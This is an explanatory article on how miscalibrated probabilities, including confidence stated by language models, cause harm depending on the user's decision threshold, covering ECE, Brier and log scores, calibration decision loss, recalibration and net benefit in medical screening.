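# How the harm from an AI's miscalibrated probabilities depends on their use

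## What calibration is and how a probability becomes a decision

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events then happen. The forecaster can be a weather service, a medical risk model or a large language model, which can give a probability that its answer is right if a user asks for one. A forecaster that gives a probability of 80% on a hundred occasions is calibrated at that level if the event happens on eighty of them, and miscalibrated if it happens on only sixty. A miscalibrated probability does harm only through what people do with it, so the same error can lead to a bad decision in one case and make no difference in another.

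### Stated probability and true frequency

The *stated probability* is the number an AI gives for how likely something is, including how likely its own answer is to be right. The *true frequency* is how often the event happens among all cases with the same stated probability. An AI is calibrated if the two match at every probability it states.

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, not of any single case. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two calibrated forecasters may give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because each number describes a different group of days.

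When the event is "this answer is right", miscalibration has a direction. Overconfidence is stating a higher probability of being right than the true frequency, and underconfidence is stating a lower one. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The model is overconfident at both levels, and more so at the lower one. Five answers are far too few to establish this, since a model that is right 90% of the time will get at least one of five answers wrong 41% of the time. The arithmetic below assumes that the same pattern holds over thousands of questions.

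A *reliability diagram* plots such a table, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The model above has points at (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), both below the diagonal because the model is overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) drew these diagrams for two image classifiers. A small, older network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They also caution that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents.

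The *expected calibration error* (ECE) brings those counts back in. It is the average gap between stated probability and true frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster states each probability:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |fₖ − pₖ|

Here, pₖ is a stated probability, fₖ is the frequency observed for it, nₖ is the number of cases that received it, and n is the total number of cases. For the ten answers, this comes to 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

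Real forecasters use many different numbers, so researchers first sort the cases into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare averages within each bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. Gopalan and Hu give an extreme case with two equally common situations, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. Without binning, a forecaster who states 50% for both has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster moves each number slightly in the right direction, to 49.9% and 50.1%, the ECE jumps to 0.499, although the forecasts have if anything improved. Binning removes this jump if both numbers fall in the same bin, but not if a boundary at 50% separates them.

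### Calibration is not skill

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide what to do today, because they never change. They lack *discrimination*, which is how well the stated probabilities rank cases where the event happens above cases where it doesn't.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or "area under the curve" (also written AUROC). Each case where the event happened is paired with each case where it did not. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the case where the event happened has the higher stated probability, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and no ranking ability gives 0.5. The forecaster who always says 30% gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Of the ten answers above, six are right and four are wrong, which makes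 24 pairs. Of these, 12 are in the correct order, 2 are in the wrong order and 10 are ties, so the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

A model can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance of rain before every dry day and 3% before every wet one has an AUC of 1, even though 3% is far too low for days when it always rains. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the order would stay the same. But no woman would then appear to have more than a 1% risk, and doctors who relied on these probabilities would advise even the women at highest risk against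 advanced surgery.

Calibration need not come first, because a miscalibrated forecaster can be more useful than a calibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) constructs a miscalibrated forecaster that states only 0%, 49%, 51% or 100%, and compares it with a calibrated one that gives no information beyond the event's overall frequency. Whatever the decision, a person who acts on the miscalibrated forecasts can expect to do at least as well as one who acts on the calibrated forecasts, and often better.

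### The decision threshold

Someone has to choose between acting and not acting: carrying an umbrella, ordering a biopsy, relying on an answer. There are two ways to go wrong. A false alarm is acting when the event does not happen, and a miss is failing to act when it does. Following Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, with no cost for a correct choice. Making the two costs add up to 1 loses nothing, since only their ratio affects the choice. If the event has probability p, then

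- acting costs (1 − p) × c on average;
- not acting costs p × (1 − c) on average.

Acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)c < p(1 − c). Expanding both sides gives c − pc < p − pc, which simplifies to p > c. So the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, is c. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 0.9, so it is better to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Van Calster and colleagues explain the same threshold as a ratio, where a doctor who acts at 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each case correctly treated.

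The derivation used the true probability, but a user has only the stated one. If the forecaster is calibrated, the user can act on the stated probability as if it were the true one. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that no rule based on a calibrated forecaster's stated probability alone does better on average than taking it at face value. Gopalan and Hu add the converse, that if taking the number at face value is the best rule in every possible decision, the forecaster must be calibrated. The guarantee is limited, because it also covers the forecaster who states 30% every morning. Taking that number at face value is the best way to use it, but still leads to poor decisions.

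The *loss from miscalibration* is how much worse off someone is when they act on the stated probability instead of the true frequency. In a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to take an umbrella, the loss is zero unless the two numbers fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Scores that reward honesty

ECE and AUC each leave something out, and a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by knowing nothing. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probabilities under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best known is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over cases. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. The expected score is

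q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Moving the stated probability up or down from that point therefore makes the expected score worse.

Not every reasonable-looking score rewards honest reporting. If the penalty is the distance between the probability and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by stating 100%. The expected penalty is 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.42 for stating 70%.

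The *log score* is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event forecast at 99% does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its worst possible value of 1, and the log score is −4.6. A forecast of 100% would have had a log score of minus infinity. Either score can also be read as an average of the losses from decisions made at many different thresholds.

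### Recalibration

Someone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can correct miscalibration without changing the forecaster. *Recalibration* replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened in past cases given that probability. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who states only 0.4 and 0.6, for events that happen 20% and 80% of the time. Recalibration changes 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8. For the ten answers, it changes 90% to 80% and 60% to 40%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.200 and leaves the AUC unchanged.

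When there are many different stated values, the usual methods fit a curve, and Guo and colleagues describe several of these methods. Histogram binning assigns each bin its observed frequency. Isotonic regression does much the same, but corrects the numbers without reversing their original order. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single constant before they become probabilities. A constant above 1 pulls the probabilities away from the extremes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted that constant for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The best value was 4.1, so the raw probabilities had been much too extreme. After the correction, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUC was 0.90.

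Recalibration works because a stated probability depends on both the information behind it and how that information is converted into a number. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes this distinction for people who judge images. Recalibration corrects the conversion, but it cannot add missing information, and it relies on new cases resembling the old ones.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

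The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct ...". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varies the scale, asking for a percentage or a number from 0 to 10, and Kumaran and colleagues had models choose among ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) survey many other methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, including two that do not rely on the model's own report. One is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. The other is to read off the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines asking with reading off probabilities.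 It averages the ten possible digits at the point where the model is about to write one after "0.", weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' stated confidences clustered between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

The method of asking also changes the result. Kim and Kang took five small open models, kept every answer fixed and measured the probabilities of the words in that answer after different prompts. The probabilities averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. A recalibration fitted in one setting did not carry over to the other. Calling a language model calibrated therefore makes little sense without giving the prompt and the method.

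AI agents work through a task in many steps, and Lin and colleagues show that calibration at each step does not imply calibration about the whole task. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35% if the errors are independent and 90% if they always occur together.

### Four users of one number

In the earlier example, the model's answers are right 40% of the time when it gives them a probability of 60%. If relying on a wrong answer is as bad as discarding a right one, the threshold for relying on an answer is 50%.

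A user who takes a miscalibrated probability at face value relies on the answer and, over many such answers, ends up worse off. The loss from miscalibration is defined as this user's loss.

Someone who uses only the ranking needs discrimination but not calibration, because they never compare the number with a threshold. An editor with time to check five of the ten answers will check the five marked 60%, and would choose the same five if the labels were 6% and 9%. Flores and colleagues give the example of a hospital allocating a fixed number of intensive-care beds.

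With experience, a reader can learn that a model's 60% means 40%. Hu and Wu describe a decision-maker who learns to make such corrections after seeing enough forecasts and outcomes. This reader treats the 60% as 40% and doesn't rely on the answer. Raising the threshold applied to the stated number has the same effect. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) contrasts an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how signals relate to outcomes, with people who have only the signal in front of them. People need feedback to learn what a model's number means, and what they learn can stop applying when the model or prompt changes.

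Most people asking for advice probably have a view of their own and move part of the way towards the AI's. Suppose the AI gives a miscalibrated 60% probability that an answer is right, and two people each give that figure the same weight as their own estimate. The one who started at 30% ends up at 45% and does not rely on the answer. The one who started at 50% ends up at 55% and relies on it, which is the wrong choice.

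## A rain forecast that is miscalibrated and does no harm

Suppose the forecaster from Hu and Wu's recalibration example is forecasting rain. On half the days the forecaster states a 40% chance, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other half the stated chance is 60%, and it rains on 80% of them. Every forecast is 20 points off, so the ECE is 0.2. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the stated chance is 50% or more loses nothing, because they leave it at home on the 40% days and take it on the 60% days, as they would if they knew the true frequencies.

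A person with a 50% threshold minds carrying an umbrella on a dry day as much as getting caught in the rain without one. Suppose instead that the threshold is 30%, with a loss of 0.3 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.7 for getting caught without one. When the forecast is 40%, this person takes an umbrella. Since 80% of those days stay dry, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 a day, compared with 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for leaving it at home. On the 60% days, taking the umbrella is the right choice under both the forecast and the true chance of rain. The miscalibration therefore adds a loss of 0.10 on half the days, or 0.05 a day overall.

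Lower the threshold further, to 10%, and the loss disappears again. Someone who dislikes rain that much takes the umbrella at 40%, and would also take it at 20%. The same arithmetic gives the daily cost at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Cost, acting on stated probabilities | Cost, acting on true frequencies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 39% | 0.195 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
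| 41% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Two people with thresholds of 39% and 41% want nearly the same thing from a forecast, but the error almost doubles one person's losses and doesn't affect the other's.

### How large the loss is

Take all the days with the same stated probability p, and let q be their true frequency of rain. For a person with threshold c, the cost formulas in the previous section give the difference between carrying the umbrella and leaving it:

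(1 − q)c − q(1 − c) = c − q.

So the wrong choice costs |c − q| more than the right one. Since a face-value user goes wrong only when the threshold lies between p and q, the rule is:

loss = |c − q| if c lies between p and q, and 0 otherwise.

The stated probability determines whether there is a loss, but the size of the loss is the distance from the threshold to the true frequency. For the person with a 30% threshold, the extra loss on a day with a true frequency of 20% is 0.10 whether the forecaster says 31% or 95%.

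The loss never exceeds the gap between p and q, and it comes close to that only when the threshold is right next to the stated probability, as for the person at 39%. If the threshold is close to the true frequency, the two actions are almost equally good, so the wrong choice does little harm.

### The worst case over all decisions

People use a rain forecast to decide more than whether to carry an umbrella, and the forecaster rarely knows what those decisions are. Hu and Wu therefore define a measure that covers all of them. The *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the most that recalibrating the forecasts could raise the average payoff of someone who takes them at face value, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of possible actions. Payoffs are limited because doubling the stakes doubles the loss, so without a limit the worst case would be infinite. CDL is zero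 only for a calibrated forecaster.

A bound from Gopalan and Hu limits the CDL to at most 0.2 for the forecaster who states 40% and 60%, and a decision with three options can bring the loss arbitrarily close to that limit. A person can bet on rain and receive 1 if it rains, bet on dry weather and receive 1 if it stays dry, or accept a sure payment of slightly more than 0.6. On a 40% day, the bet on dry weather looks worth 0.6, so the person accepts the sure payment, although the bet is really worth 0.8. On a 60% day, they pass up the bet on rain for the same reason, so they lose almost 0.2 a day on average.

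The umbrella decision can't lead to this much loss because its single threshold can't lie both between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The three-option decision has two thresholds, one just below 40% and one just above 60%, and each accounts for the loss on half the days. More complicated decisions also break down into threshold decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula based on this fact, in which CDL is at least the worst average loss at any single threshold, with costs c and 1 − c, and at most twice that loss. Here the worst single-threshold loss is 0.1, so the CDL of 0.2 is the highest the formula allows.

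### What ECE guarantees

Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound covers every user who takes the forecaster's probabilities at face value. If the forecaster has an ECE of 0.02, such a user loses at most 0.04 per decision on average when the best and worst payoffs differ by 1, or £4 when they differ by £100. The lower bound is much weaker. An ECE of 0.2 means that a user would lose at least 0.04 on some decision, but there may be nobody who faces that decision.

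Gopalan and Hu show how far apart two forecasters with the same ECE can be. With an ECE of 0.05, their examples work out as follows:

- One forecaster always states 50%, and the event happens 55% of the time. Someone who earns 1 for a correct guess, and guesses "yes" only above 50%, is right 45% of the time when they could be right 55% of the time. The loss is 0.10, twice the ECE.
- Another forecaster's numbers run evenly from 5% to 100%, and each is 5 points too high. Wherever the threshold is, only forecasts less than 5 points above it lead to a wrong choice, and these are about one in nineteen. The CDL is at most 0.0026.

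The same average error does nearly forty times as much harm when all the forecasts are at the threshold. This matters for language models because their stated confidences tend to cluster at a few round numbers between 80% and 100%, as the previous section described. A user whose threshold is just below one of those numbers may make the wrong choice in a large share of cases.

Sampling noise usually looks more like the evenly spread case. Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts, 100 at each whole percentage, and every observed frequency is 10 points off, so the ECE is 0.1. At any one threshold, only about 20 of the 100 percentages are close enough to cause a mistake, and most of those mistakes cause little loss, so the CDL is at most about 0.02. Hu and Wu used this difference to design a forecasting method for the hardest setting, in which an opponent who knows the method chooses the weather.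 Over T days, the method's expected CDL shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, which is faster in the long run than any method can guarantee for ECE.

A second pair of bounds uses the average squared gap between stated probability and true frequency:

average squared gap ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × √(average squared gap).

The lower bound holds because the average squared gap is itself the loss in one particular decision, where a person names a probability and receives a payoff based on the Brier score: 1 minus the squared distance between that probability and the outcome. This is also why recalibrating the ten answers in the previous section lowered their Brier score by 0.025, the average of squared gaps of 0.01 and 0.04 in equal shares. The upper bound allows a loss of 0.02 per decision even when the average squared gap is only 0.0001, so readers should take the square root of a calibration error reported in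 squared units before deciding that it is small.

### U-calibration: is the forecast better than none?

CDL compares a forecaster with a recalibrated version of itself. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a comparison that is easier to beat, a forecaster who states the overall frequency of rain every day. The *U-calibration error* is the most that someone can lose, across all decisions with bounded payoffs, by following the forecasts instead of acting on that fixed frequency.

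For Hu and Wu's forecaster this error is zero. It rains on half of all days, so a person with a 30% threshold who ignores the forecasts always takes an umbrella, for an average loss of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 a day. Following the forecasts leads to the same choices and the same loss. At thresholds between 40% and 60%, a person who follows the forecasts loses 0.10 a day, and one who ignores them loses at least 0.20. At all other thresholds, both make the same choices. Nobody is worse off for following the forecasts, even though the person with the 30% threshold could have lost only 0.10 a day.

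Hu and Wu give a more extreme case, in which a forecaster states 25% before every dry day and 75% before every wet one. The U-calibration error is again zero. But someone with a 20% threshold carries an umbrella on every dry day, even though the forecasts perfectly separate dry days from wet ones. U-calibration error is never larger than CDL, so calibrated forecasts always have a U-calibration error of zero. A zero error means only that following the forecasts is no worse than having none.

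Some forecasters with respectable scores leave a user worse off than ignoring them would. Kleinberg and colleagues describe one that states only 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, in a place where half the days are wet. Its Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50%. A user with a 10% threshold leaves the umbrella at home on the 0% days, and 20% of those days turn out wet. Their average loss is 0.10 a day, compared with 0.05 if they ignored the forecasts and always carried an umbrella. Changing the score does not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper scoring rule, there are forecasts that score as well as the fixed forecast and still leave some user clearly worse off.

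For both this forecaster and the one who states 40% and 60%, the true frequencies are 20% and 80%, and every stated number is 20 points off. They have the same ECE (0.2), AUC, Brier score and CDL, but their errors go in opposite directions. When the true frequency is 20%, the forecaster who states 40% moves towards the overall frequency and hides part of what they know, while the one who states 0% moves away from it and claims knowledge they don't have. The log score distinguishes the two because it gives an infinite penalty for stating 0% before a wet day.

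Who is harmed also depends on the direction of the error. The 40% and 60% forecasts harm people with thresholds between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, while the 0% and 100% forecasts harm people with thresholds below 20% or above 80%. For people in the second group, one mistake is more than four times as bad as the other.

### When the user has learned what the numbers mean

Only someone who takes the stated probability at face value suffers these losses. Gopalan and Hu prove that no rule for using a forecaster's numbers does better than recalibrating them and then taking them at face value. So a person who has learned that it rains 20% of the time after a 40% forecast and 80% of the time after a 60% forecast loses nothing at any threshold. The forecaster who states 0% and 100% is equally useful to this person, since those numbers also correspond to 20% and 80%. CDL measures the most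 a user can gain from knowing how to recalibrate the forecasts.

Learning the true frequency takes time, but the user only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. With a 30% threshold, telling 20% from 30% with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes 64 days with a 40% forecast, spread over about four months. With a 39% threshold, it takes 18 such days. With a 21% threshold, it would take 6,400, but the harm from the mistake is only 0.01 each time, so the most harmful errors are the quickest to notice. Until then, a careful person can choose a safer threshold.

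This works because the forecaster uses only two numbers. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose numbers fall anywhere between one third and two thirds, to unlimited precision, so no number comes up twice. A user who tried to learn the meaning of each number separately would learn nothing, because each has an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%. For the same reason, a CDL computed from the record is at least 1/9 however long the record is, although the true value is zero.

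Their remedy is for users to round the forecasts and act on the rounded number. Coarse rounding discards information and fine rounding leaves too few cases at each value, so their measure uses the level of rounding that balances the two problems. A user who rounds this way is guaranteed to lose at most four times the measured value in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. The measure also needs less data than a version of ECE that gives the same kind of guarantee, because halving the sampling error takes roughly four times as many forecasts instead of eight.

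A user who has learned to correct for a forecaster's errors can also lose out when the forecaster improves. Suppose the weather service fixes its model, so that 40% now means 40%. Someone with a 30% threshold who still reads it as 20% leaves the umbrella at home, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 instead of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The rule for the loss still holds if we replace the stated probability with the one the user infers. The better calibration increases this person's expected loss by 0.10 on each such day, the same amount that the original error added for a naive user.

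Users may also know things that the forecaster does not. Jessica Hullman (2024) points out in a blog post that taking a calibrated number at face value is the best policy only for someone with no other information. Suppose the sky is dark by breakfast on a third of the days when a calibrated forecaster states 20%. It rains on 50% of the dark days and 5% of the others, which averages to 20%. A person with a 30% threshold who follows the forecast leaves the umbrella at home on the dark days too, and loses 0.20 on each. The CDL is zero because no rule based on the forecast alone would do better, but a rule that also took the sky into account would. Hullman notes that people usually expect a human expert, such as a doctor, to add this kind of information to a model's prediction.

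### Many users, one forecast

Hu and Wu's forecaster does no harm to a person with a 50% threshold, but a weather service with a million users has reason to object to it, because their thresholds differ. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 40% of users lose something. A service that knew how thresholds were distributed could average the loss over them, as some evaluations of medical tests do. Without that knowledge, it needs calibrated forecasts, which users can safely take at face value whatever their threshold. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* gives this as a reason to want calibration even when people's weights for the two mistakes differ from the model's, since each person can then apply their own weights to the real risk.

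The service can do the learning once for all its users by recalibrating. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, ask when this is possible without knowing what the users want. Even a rough estimate of CDL is infeasible if every correction is allowed, for the reason that Bairaktari and colleagues' example shows, but the problem becomes manageable if corrections must keep the forecasts in order. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, then produces a single correction that comes close to the best order-preserving one for every decision at once.

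An order-preserving correction is enough for Hu and Wu's forecaster, because 20% and 80% are in the same order as 40% and 60%. It would not be enough if the days marked 60% were drier than the days marked 40%. Bairaktari and colleagues object to the restriction because users can't easily check whether a forecaster's errors are of the right kind. Users can, however, round forecasts themselves.

Sometimes a service has to choose between two forecasters that are both miscalibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* proposes a measure for this, the informativeness gap, which is the largest advantage that one forecaster has over another in any decision, again with a limit on the stakes. U-calibration and CDL are special cases, in which one of the two is the fixed overall frequency or the recalibrated version of the other. The gap can be positive in both directions, as it is for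 the two forecasters above:

| User's threshold | Daily cost with 40% and 60% forecasts | Daily cost with 0% and 100% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Which forecaster is better depends on who uses the forecasts. Recalibration makes the two forecasters identical, with both stating 20% and 80%, so there is no longer a choice to make.

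## Medical screening, where the two mistakes cost different amounts

A missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary test. Suppose a doctor considers it nine times as bad, and therefore orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 10%. The doctor relies on risk estimates from an AI model that is miscalibrated for two groups of patients. The model estimates a 90% risk for the first group, but 70% of them have cancer. It estimates an 8% risk for the second group, but 14% of them have cancer.

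The 20-point error does no harm, because the doctor orders the biopsy either way. The 6-point error leads the doctor to send home patients who should have had a biopsy. If a missed cancer counts as 0.9 units of harm and an unnecessary biopsy as 0.1, then by the rule from the rain example, the loss per patient is the true frequency minus the threshold, 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04. Among 1,000 such patients, 140 have cancer and the doctor misses all of them. Ordering biopsies for all 1,000 would mean 860 unnecessary ones, which are about as bad as 96 missed cancers. The miscalibration therefore does about as much harm as 44 missed cancers per 1,000 patients.

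### Scores as averages over thresholds

People who evaluate a model often don't know what threshold its users will apply, because guidelines disagree and patients weigh the two mistakes differently. One answer is to average the loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. By the same rule, the loss rises from zero at the true frequency q to |p − q| at the stated probability p and is zero elsewhere, so the average is the area of a triangle with base and height |p − q|:

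average loss = ½(p − q)².

Averaged over all thresholds, the loss is 0.02 for patients with a stated risk of 90% and 0.0018 for those with a stated risk of 8%. The first error is eleven times as bad as the second by this measure, even though it causes no loss for this doctor and the second causes a loss of 0.04.

The same method gives the total harm from using a model, including the part that no recalibration could remove. The calculation starts with one patient whose stated risk is s.

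- If the patient has cancer, every threshold above s leads to a miss, which costs 1 − c. Adding these up from s to 1 gives ½(1 − s)².
- If the patient does not have cancer, every threshold below s leads to a false alarm, which costs c. Adding these up from 0 to s gives ½s².

Both results equal half the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The average loss over evenly spread thresholds is therefore half the Brier score, so the Brier score weights a threshold of 90% the same as one of 10%.

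Sources differ on the factor of one half. Flores and colleagues, who credit the result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and others, leave it out, although their proof ends with a Brier score equal to twice the average cost. The factor is one half if the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 1, as they do here, and 1 if they add up to 2. This choice never changes which of two models has the better score, but it can make published figures look inconsistent.

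The log score weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)). For a patient with cancer, the harm 1 − c times this weight is 1/c, which integrates to −ln s over thresholds from s to 1. For a patient without cancer, the result is −ln(1 − s). These are exactly the log score's penalties, with no factor of one half. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%. Thresholds between 1% and 10% get slightly more total weight than those between 10% and 50%. This suits screening for rare and serious diseases better than equal weights do, but the log score gives thresholds between 90% and 99%, where a false alarm is the worse mistake, as much weight as those between 1% and 10%.

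Even the AUC is an average of this kind if the model is calibrated. Flores and colleagues cite a 2009 result by the statistician David Hand, in which the thresholds have the same distribution as the model's predicted probabilities. If a model gives most patients a low risk, its AUC mostly reflects its performance at low thresholds. Hand objected that the weight given to a missed cancer then depends on the model, which was trained only to estimate how likely cancer is.

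### Does the Brier score measure usefulness to doctors?

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that equal weights lead to bad choices in medicine. In their main example, cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of surgical patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but leaving affected ones in lets the cancer return. They compare two yes-or-no tests. The sensitive test detects 95% of the patients with spread but gives a false alarm for 50% of those without it. The specific test detects 50% and gives a false alarm for 5%. They also compare prediction models that rank patients equally well (each has an AUC of 0.75) but differ in calibration. One adds 1 to the log-odds of every risk, turning a true 20% into about 40%, and another subtracts 1, turning it into about 8%.

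As an alternative to the Brier score they recommend *net benefit*, which is the share of all patients whom doctors rightly treat, minus a penalty for the share they treat unnecessarily:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × c/(1 − c).

At a threshold of 5%, a missed case is as bad as 19 unnecessary treatments, so each false positive subtracts 1/19 as much from the net benefit as a true positive adds. A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold.

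| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| Model that overstates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.042 |
| Model that understates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.041 |

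The specific test has a much better Brier score than the sensitive one, but using it at a 5% threshold is worse than treating everyone. The model that understates risk also has a better Brier score than the one that overstates it, although overstating is the safer error when a miss does so much harm. Assel and colleagues cite a published comparison of Zika tests with nearly the same problem. A test that detected 81% of cases had a much worse Brier score than one that detected 29%, because the second test rarely gave false alarms.

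The averaging argument explains the disagreement. At a threshold c, the average loss per patient is 0.40c + 0.01(1 − c) for the sensitive test and 0.04c + 0.10(1 − c) for the specific test. The two are equal at a threshold of 20%, so their net benefit is the same there. The sensitive test is better below 20% and the specific test above it. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so four fifths of its weight falls on thresholds where the specific test is better. Most of that weight is irrelevant to a surgeon who would never wait for a 60% risk before removing lymph nodes.

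Assel and colleagues have used the Brier score in the early stages of building models, and don't object to it in general. They acknowledge that they didn't examine versions of the score that penalise the two mistakes differently.

### Scoring only the plausible thresholds

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the averaging. Their *bounded Brier score* averages costs over a range of plausible thresholds, from a to b. Computing it requires only one change, which is to move any number outside the range to the nearest end of it. They call this clipping. With costs that add up to 1, the average cost over the range is

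[mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)),

where s is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The second term removes the squared distance that clipping creates even for perfect forecasts.

With a range of 5% to 20%, the sensitive test has an average loss of 0.059 and the specific test 0.093, so the sensitive test now ranks better, as a surgeon would want. Flores and colleagues report 0.12 and 0.18 for the same tests, about double, because they leave out the factor of one half. The order of the two miscalibrated patient groups also changes. Both 90% and 70% clip to 20%, so the error between them adds no loss, while the error between 8% and 14% adds 0.012 on average.

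In a rerun of all Assel and colleagues' comparisons, the bounded score ranked the methods almost the same way as net benefit at 5%. But the rerun can't match the original exactly. Its "well calibrated" model has a worse Brier score (0.17) than the model that understates risk (0.15), which is impossible if the two rank patients identically and the first is calibrated. This problem doesn't affect the two yes-or-no tests, which are enough to make the point.

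The bounded score from 5% to 20% is still proper, but when a patient's risk is outside that range, a forecaster can report a different probability and get the same expected score. If the risk is 70%, for example, any report above 20% does equally well. A hospital that later uses the model for a decision with a 50% threshold therefore can't rely on a good bounded score.

At any single threshold, cost and net benefit contain the same information:

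net benefit = share of patients with the disease − cost / (1 − c).

Net benefit and the cost version differ only when someone averages over thresholds, because dividing by 1 − c changes the weights. Flores and colleagues argue for averaging costs, using prostate cancer as an example. Patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree on how bad the side effects of treatment are. A man who dreads the side effects gains less from treatment even when he needs it. Net benefit gives every correctly treated patient a value of 1, whatever the threshold. The cost version subtracts the burden of treatment from that value, so it accounts for these differences.

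Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, objects to net benefit because its size is hard to interpret. Ferrer prefers to divide the cost of using the model by the cost of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is lower. A result above 1 means using the model does more harm than ignoring it. At the 5% threshold, the sensitive test gets 0.74 and the specific test gets 2.4.

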